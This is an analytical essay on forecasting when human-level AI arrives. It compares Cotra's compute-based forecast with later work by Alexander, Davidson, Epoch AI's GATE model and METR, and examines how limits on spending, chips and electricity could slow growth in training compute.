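Cotra predicted training compute well, but her date now looks far too late. In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, blamed her estimate of algorithmic progress. He compared forecasts of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. By his figures, training compute grew 3.6-fold a year and better methods made each operation three times as useful, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close, but she expected better methods to add about 30% a year, and they added 200%.

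Alexander attributed the error to the test Cotra had relied on, which was matching AlexNet at recognizing images. He argued that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that task, while the most advanced models still left a lot of room for better methods. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast. Two years after her forecast, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had guessed that methods would improve faster than she assumed. He also argued that the forecast was overconfident because she had used single values for such uncertain quantities.

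Alexander took his growth rates from a 2025 review by John Crox, who was updating a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson's model extended Cotra's by modeling how AI could speed up AI research. Some problems with the comparison make spending look less important than it was.

The 3.6-fold growth in training compute equals the product of the growth rates that Epoch AI measured for the number of chips, chip speed and run length. If Alexander's figure comes from those rates, his number for spending is the growth in the number of chips, 1.69-fold a year, and longer runs are counted separately. Cotra measured price-performance as total operations per dollar, so a longer run already costs more in her model, although Alexander wrote that she ignored the length of runs. The spending growth to compare with her forecast therefore includes longer runs and is about 2.6-fold a year. That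 is far above the 1.4-fold or so that she expected after 2025, although she had expected much faster growth in the five years before that.

Alexander also wrote that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. That seems to be a slip, since 3.6 is Alexander's figure for measured growth in training compute. Cotra's inputs imply that effective compute grows about 2.4-fold a year after 2025, and Crox put Davidson's figure at about 2.5-fold.

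Alexander reported that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with the measured growth rates, but Crox had also lowered the model's compute requirement. He judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work of AI research, and concluded that full automation would take about 2 × 10³² FLOP with the methods of 2022, instead of Davidson's 10³⁶. The faster growth rates alone moved the model's date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together they gave late 2028, and Crox settled on about 2030 after allowing for growth to slow down.

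In a published reply to Alexander, a critic argued that he had been too kind to Cotra. The critic thought the compute requirement was the hard part of the forecast and that she had got it seriously wrong. Alexander had defended her comparisons with biology by saying that the highest and lowest canceled out, leaving a plausible one in the middle. The critic answered that there is little reason to trust the middle estimate of a method that also produces absurd ones, such as an estimate based on the computing done by all the nematode worms in evolutionary history. Crox's results support the critic's view that the requirement is important, since changing it moved Davidson's date more than changing the growth rates did.

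The reply also disputed Alexander's view that no change of method had undermined the forecast, citing the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter defended Cotra, arguing that letting a model compute for longer before each answer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

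This disagreement affects which budget a forecaster should track. If a model's abilities depend partly on how long it computes before answering, the cost of its final training run understates what its developer spends to get those abilities. This extra computation may also help explain why company spending on computing has grown three- or fourfold a year while the highest known cost of a single training run has only doubled. Running models for customers and doing more experiments would also widen that gap, and the published totals don't separate the three uses.

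### How much freezing the budget matters when methods improve quickly

We can test Alexander's conclusion by changing one of Cotra's inputs at a time. The table shows when a developer could afford a training run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, Cotra's medium-horizon median. We calculated these dates ourselves, using her price trend and a budget of $1 billion in 2025. In the second and third rows, the budget grows no faster than the economy once it reaches her cap of 1% of US output.

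| Budget after 2025 | Methods halve the compute needed every 3 years | Methods cut it threefold every year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $1 billion | 2061 | 2038 |
| Doubles every 2 years | 2048 | 2036 |
| Grows 2.4-fold a year | 2048 | 2034 |

Alexander's conclusion holds even though he understated the growth in spending. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress moves the forecast from 2048 to about 2036, but the date stays at 2048 if only the growth in spending is corrected, because the budget reaches its cap before then even at Cotra's rate.

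Freezing the budget delays the date from 2048 to 2061 in the left-hand column but by only two to four years in the right-hand one. With slow algorithmic progress, a developer on a frozen budget has to wait mainly for cheaper chips. The delay is much shorter when better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, because those methods then account for most of the progress.

The measured growth rates give a similar result over a shorter period. After five years, the budget for one run would be 80 times as large if it grew 2.4-fold a year, and about 500 times as large if it grew 3.5-fold. With price-performance doubling every 1.7 years, a developer who kept to the original budget would need another 11 to 15 years to afford the same training compute. If methods also improved threefold a year, the developer would reach the same effective compute in only three or four more years.

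These shorter delays assume that researchers would have found the same methods without the larger budgets. That is doubtful, because researchers have to test new ideas on computers, as Moravec did on his slow machine in the 1970s, and the benefits of some ideas appear only in large models. If frozen budgets had also slowed algorithmic progress, the delay would be longer than three or four years.

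## Models in which spending responds to progress and meets limits

Cotra's budget doubles every two years after 2025, however useful AI turns out to be. Real budgets depend on results, as when funders lost interest in AI in the 1970s and when investment surged after ChatGPT. Two later models therefore make spending depend on what AI can do or is expected to do. They also need some limit on spending, since nobody can spend more than the economy produces.

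### Davidson's wake-up rule

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's estimates of how much training compute advanced AI needs, but replaced her spending schedule. He split the cost of the largest training run into two parts:

spending on the largest run = world spending on AI computing × share of that computing used for the largest run

The rule for both parts changes when investors "wake up" to what AI is worth, which happens once AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that employers would profit from automating the tasks and could make the necessary changes within a year.

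World spending then doubles every three years. Davidson based this rate on recent chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime. The share going to the largest run rises faster until it reaches a limit. He says both that this share triples each year and that it grows at a continuous rate of 72%, which would only about double it each year. If the share has room to rise tenfold, it reaches the limit in two to three years, and the budget for the largest run grows 16- to 21-fold in that time. After that, the budget grows only as fast as world spending, at 26% a year, until it reaches about 1% of world output. Cotra's budget slows much earlier, growing 3% a year after it reaches about $200 billion.

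AI also raises the budget by enlarging the economy. If economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. AI takes over some of the research into better chips and methods, so each dollar also buys more effective compute.

| FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Date in Cotra's model | Date in Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2043 | 2038 |
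| 10³⁶ | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson's dates are for AI that could automate nearly all cognitive work, a more demanding standard than Cotra's. With the full range of possible requirements, his median was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model.

Davidson attributed most of the difference, about six years, to AI systems below human level, which speed up research and economic growth, and about two years to faster growth in the share of world output spent on a training run. The two effects overlap, because economic growth also increases spending on chips. Other changes to the model delayed the date slightly.

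Davidson called his investment rules "hacky" because he had guessed how investors would react without modeling their incentives. His guess for world spending was too low. He assumed growth of 1.26-fold a year, but the largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment 1.7-fold a year, and the surge began when AI could do very little of the world's work. His guess for the share of spending that goes to training is harder to check, because estimates of training costs disagree. If those costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, the share has been doubling every year, which matches the lower of his two figures. If they have only doubled each year, as the record cost of a single run has, the share has hardly risen.

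### Investment chosen for its return

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced a model that uses the expected return on investment to calculate how much is invested. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where "endogenous" means that the model calculates investment instead of taking it as an input. Like many economists, Epoch AI simplified the problem by assuming that a single planner runs the world economy for the benefit of its people.

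In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), the planner divides each year's output, Y, between consumption and four kinds of investment:

L · c + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K ≤ Y.

L is the number of people and c is what each of them consumes. I_Q pays for computing hardware, I_H and I_S pay for research into better hardware and software, and I_K pays for other capital, such as buildings and machinery. The planner chooses the amounts that maximize

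∫ e^(−(β − g)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt,

where t is time and g is population growth. This adds up the benefit that people get from consumption in every future year. A higher β gives less weight to later years, and a higher η makes an extra dollar matter less to people who already consume a lot.

These equations contain no fixed budget for AI. The planner moves money into computing as long as another dollar there does more good in the future than a dollar of consumption does today. The return comes from automation. Once effective compute passes a starting threshold, each tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks to those AI can do, until it can do them all.

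The main brake on spending is that computing becomes more expensive when the planner buys it quickly, because chip factories take about two years to build. To get computing that would normally cost I_q dollars, the planner has to pay

I_Q = Q / (χaH) · [(1 + a · I_q · H / Q)^χ − 1],

where Q is the world's existing stock of computing and H is the computing that a dollar normally buys. The constants a and χ determine how steeply the price rises, and Epoch AI considered values of χ above 2. For example, if χ is 3 and a is one year, adding as much computing in a year as the world already has costs 2.3 times the normal price. Adding three times as much as it already has costs seven times the normal price.

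Even with this brake, the planner in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The five largest cloud companies invested about $380 billion that year, or about 1.5% as much, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation is worth that amount annually, $25 trillion pays for itself by bringing automation forward six months.

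Potlogea and Ho tried to explain the gap between this result and real investment. A company that invents something can't capture all the benefits, so they made the planner undervalue research tenfold, but this barely changed the figure for 2025. They then made the planner unsure how far automation could go, with a 50% chance that it would stop at 30% of tasks. Together, the two changes cut AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. They suggested other reasons, such as fear of future taxes and regulation, but could not identify the main one.

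Under its standard settings, the model also shows the world economy growing 23% in 2027. That rate astonished the hosts of a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, and Potlogea and Ho also considered it extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says that GATE's outputs are not its own forecasts and that their general pattern is more reliable than the numbers.

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper, recommended adding taxes, subsidies and other influences that make real investment differ from the planner's. Some of these could raise spending, such as when one company is likely to dominate the market and rivals overinvest for a chance to be that company. Golub also pointed out that investors ignore the harm AI might do to others, so actual spending isn't necessarily lower than would be best for society. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had the opposite complaint from the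 podcast hosts. Even GATE's more extreme scenarios were much slower than he expected. He thought the model in effect ignored AI systems that work faster or better than people, and that such systems might speed up research and the building of chip factories.

Moravec based his budget on the cost of one worker, while GATE's planner considers the wages of all workers. Moravec's budget was far too small and the planner's is far too large, because the potential value of human-level AI doesn't determine how much investors will spend before they know how to build it. But GATE shows why a company might rationally spend heavily on AI long before it earns the money back.

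### What a ceiling does to the forecast

At some point, spending can grow only as fast as the economy. With Cotra's inputs, affordable computing doubles 0.9 times a year, or once every 1.1 years, while spending is still doubling every two. An economy that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Once spending can only keep pace with it, the number of doublings a year falls to

1/2.5 + 1/23 = 0.44,

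or one doubling every 2.3 years.

Once spending reaches its ceiling, the amount of compute developers can afford grows more slowly, so human-level AI is less likely to arrive in any given year. A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute human-level AI needs can spread the probability over a wide range of requirements. The chance that it arrives in a given year is the probability assigned to the part of the range that developers can first afford that year. With slower growth, that part is smaller.

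If the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range of 22 orders of magnitude, the width of Cotra's distribution, then each of the 73 doublings in that range has a 1.4% chance of being the one that meets it. The table counts doublings of effective compute, which includes gains from better methods.

| Growth rates | Doublings a year before the ceiling | After it | Chance of arrival in a year before the ceiling | After it |
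|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, with methods halving the requirement every 3 years | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Recent estimates, with methods improving threefold a year throughout | 4.0 | 2.2 | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Recent estimates, with methods slowing as much as computing | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.4% | 1.4% |

According to recent estimates, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and price-performance grows 1.49-fold. The percentages given for the arrival of human-level AI are probabilities as of the start of the forecast. If it still hasn't arrived after several years, the chance for the next year is somewhat higher, because the remaining probability is spread over a smaller range.

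Cotra considered some requirements more likely than others, so the yearly chance in her forecast also depends on which part of the range developers are passing through. If spending reaches its ceiling just before they get to the most likely requirements, the yearly chance could rise again afterwards, though it would still be lower than if spending had kept growing.

Davidson's model has a similar slowdown once the largest run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. Without help from AI in research, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year before this point and 0.4 after it. He defined the gap as the increase in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Crossing a gap of two orders of magnitude takes two to three years, because developers can cover much of it while the share is rising. A gap of four orders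 of magnitude takes about eight years, mostly at the slower rate.

A spending ceiling defined as a share of output also rises as output grows. In GATE, even with all the model's constraints on growth switched on, the world economy grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. Spending held to a constant share of that economy would double every six years, and with Cotra's price trend, affordable computing would double every 1.8 years instead of every 2.3. The ceiling therefore matters most if AI adds little to economic growth until shortly before it reaches human level.

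GATE also has a physical ceiling of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, based on how much heat the Earth can get rid of. That is several hundred million times the annual capacity of all the world's AI chips in early 2025, so money, factories and electricity will limit computing long before heat does.

### Studies of a slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines the case in which a ceiling on computing also slows the search for better methods. It forecasts METR's time horizon, defined as how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that AI completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

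The horizon depends on effective compute, so it grows when developers use more training compute or better methods:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth from better methods).

Whitfill and colleagues then assumed that researchers find better methods by running experiments, and that ideas may get harder to find as a field advances. In the long run, this gives

growth from better methods = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute.

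Here λ measures how much faster research goes with more computing, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments use constant shares of a developer's computing, both grow at the same rate, and

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Both the horizon and compute had grown at steady rates, so the multiplier must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

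To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since models in a family use nearly the same methods. Each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the horizon by roughly 2.8, over a range of about four orders of magnitude. The gains may have been smaller for the largest models, and with only two families, they didn't consider the result decisive.

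For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which computing grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay caused by the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, completed half the time | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, completed half the time | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, completed 80% of the time | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to happen after 2028. If the gains from compute shrink for larger models, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. Treating researchers as a separate input makes little difference, since halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

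AI has already progressed faster than this forecast. By November 2026, METR put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 more doublings, so at that pace models will complete one-month tasks half the time by autumn 2027. Even with the old doubling time of seven months, they would do so in the first half of 2028. A slowdown that starts in 2028 would come too late to delay this milestone, but it could delay harder ones.

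The proportional rule also rules out AI researchers improving methods quickly without more computing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on computing would slow the horizon's growth somewhat, but that more investment in methods would partly offset this. It also predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which they now have. If that prediction is right, the delays in the table are too long.

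The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, expected no slowdown in the period that mattered most to its forecast. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips to 100 million by the end of 2027. More efficient chips contributed 1.35-fold growth and higher production 1.65-fold. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the project expected AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. A ceiling reached around 2030 would come too late to delay that date.

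The outlook after 2027 is less favorable. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the growth of world AI computing will fall from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because manufacturers can't get enough of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. At 1.25-fold a year, computing doubles about every three years, which is even slower than under Cotra's inputs once her ceiling is reached. According to *Compute Forecast*, the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work also has slower growth than the project's 2025 estimate.

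*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. Developers would also have no large new supply of human writing to train on. Of these forecasts, this one implies the longest delay for any AI system that needs much more compute than developers will have by 2029.

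### How much further spending can grow

In late 2026, investment across the AI industry was much closer to a ceiling than spending on any single training run was. Industry investment was already almost 1% of world output and would reach 10% around 2031 if it kept growing 1.7-fold a year. The most expensive known training run cost about $400 million, while Cotra's cap of 1% of US output is now roughly $335 billion. The budget for one run would reach that cap around the end of 2031 if it grew 3.5-fold a year, or in 2036 if it doubled every year.

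OpenAI can't pay for this growth from its own income. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Its computing bill for 2026 was also $50 billion, before salaries and other costs. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). If computing costs tripled again in 2027, to $150 billion, and revenue stayed at its November level, investors or lenders would have to supply at least $100 billion.

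However, third-quarter revenue was almost triple that of a year earlier, so the company could afford much more if growth resumed. OpenAI is planning for that, and its internal forecast is for data center capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI takes this to mean about 12 gigawatts, or growth of 2.5-fold a year. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the additional data centers would cost nearly $400 billion, though OpenAI can rent them from companies that pay the construction costs.

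Those companies still expect to spend more. Windfall Trust cites an estimate that investment by the five largest will double to $755 billion in 2026 and reach $1.09 trillion in 2027, or 19% of all private investment in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets in the United States. Growth would slow from 100% in 2026 to 44% in 2027. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, the amount of computing they buy would still more than double in 2027.

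Electricity may be harder to obtain than money. The International Energy Agency expects data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, twice as much as in 2025, and AI facilities to account for three-quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency blames slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment for limiting growth. Projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than the local grids can supply, and developers won't be able to build all of them.

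The agency's figures allow for much less AI computing than the AI Futures Project forecast in 2025. Three-quarters of the increase is about 390 terawatt-hours a year, or a constant 44 gigawatts, while the project estimated 435 gigawatts for 2030. Running that much hardware nonstop would take 3,800 terawatt-hours a year, almost four times what the agency expects all data centers to use. The agency's projection is based on governments' stated policies, so new policies could raise it, but probably not fourfold within a few years.

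Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that developers can find enough investment, data, hardware and energy for current trends to last until 2030, and that a change in investors' attitudes is one of the more likely reasons for them to end sooner. People have predicted the end of growth in training compute too early before. Under Carey's 2018 limits, OpenAI's trend could last until 2028 at the latest. In 2022, Georgetown University's CSET warned that high training costs and a limited supply of chips would soon slow the growth, and might already be doing so. But training compute for leading language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020.

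The case for an early ceiling is stronger for the world's total computing than for a single training run, because a developer could put more of its computing into training even if the total nearly stopped growing. If OpenAI spent half of its 2026 computing budget on one run instead of $400 million, the run would have about 60 times as much compute, equal to two and a half years of growth at the recent rate. But that would leave OpenAI much less computing for experiments and for serving the customers whose payments help fund the next run.
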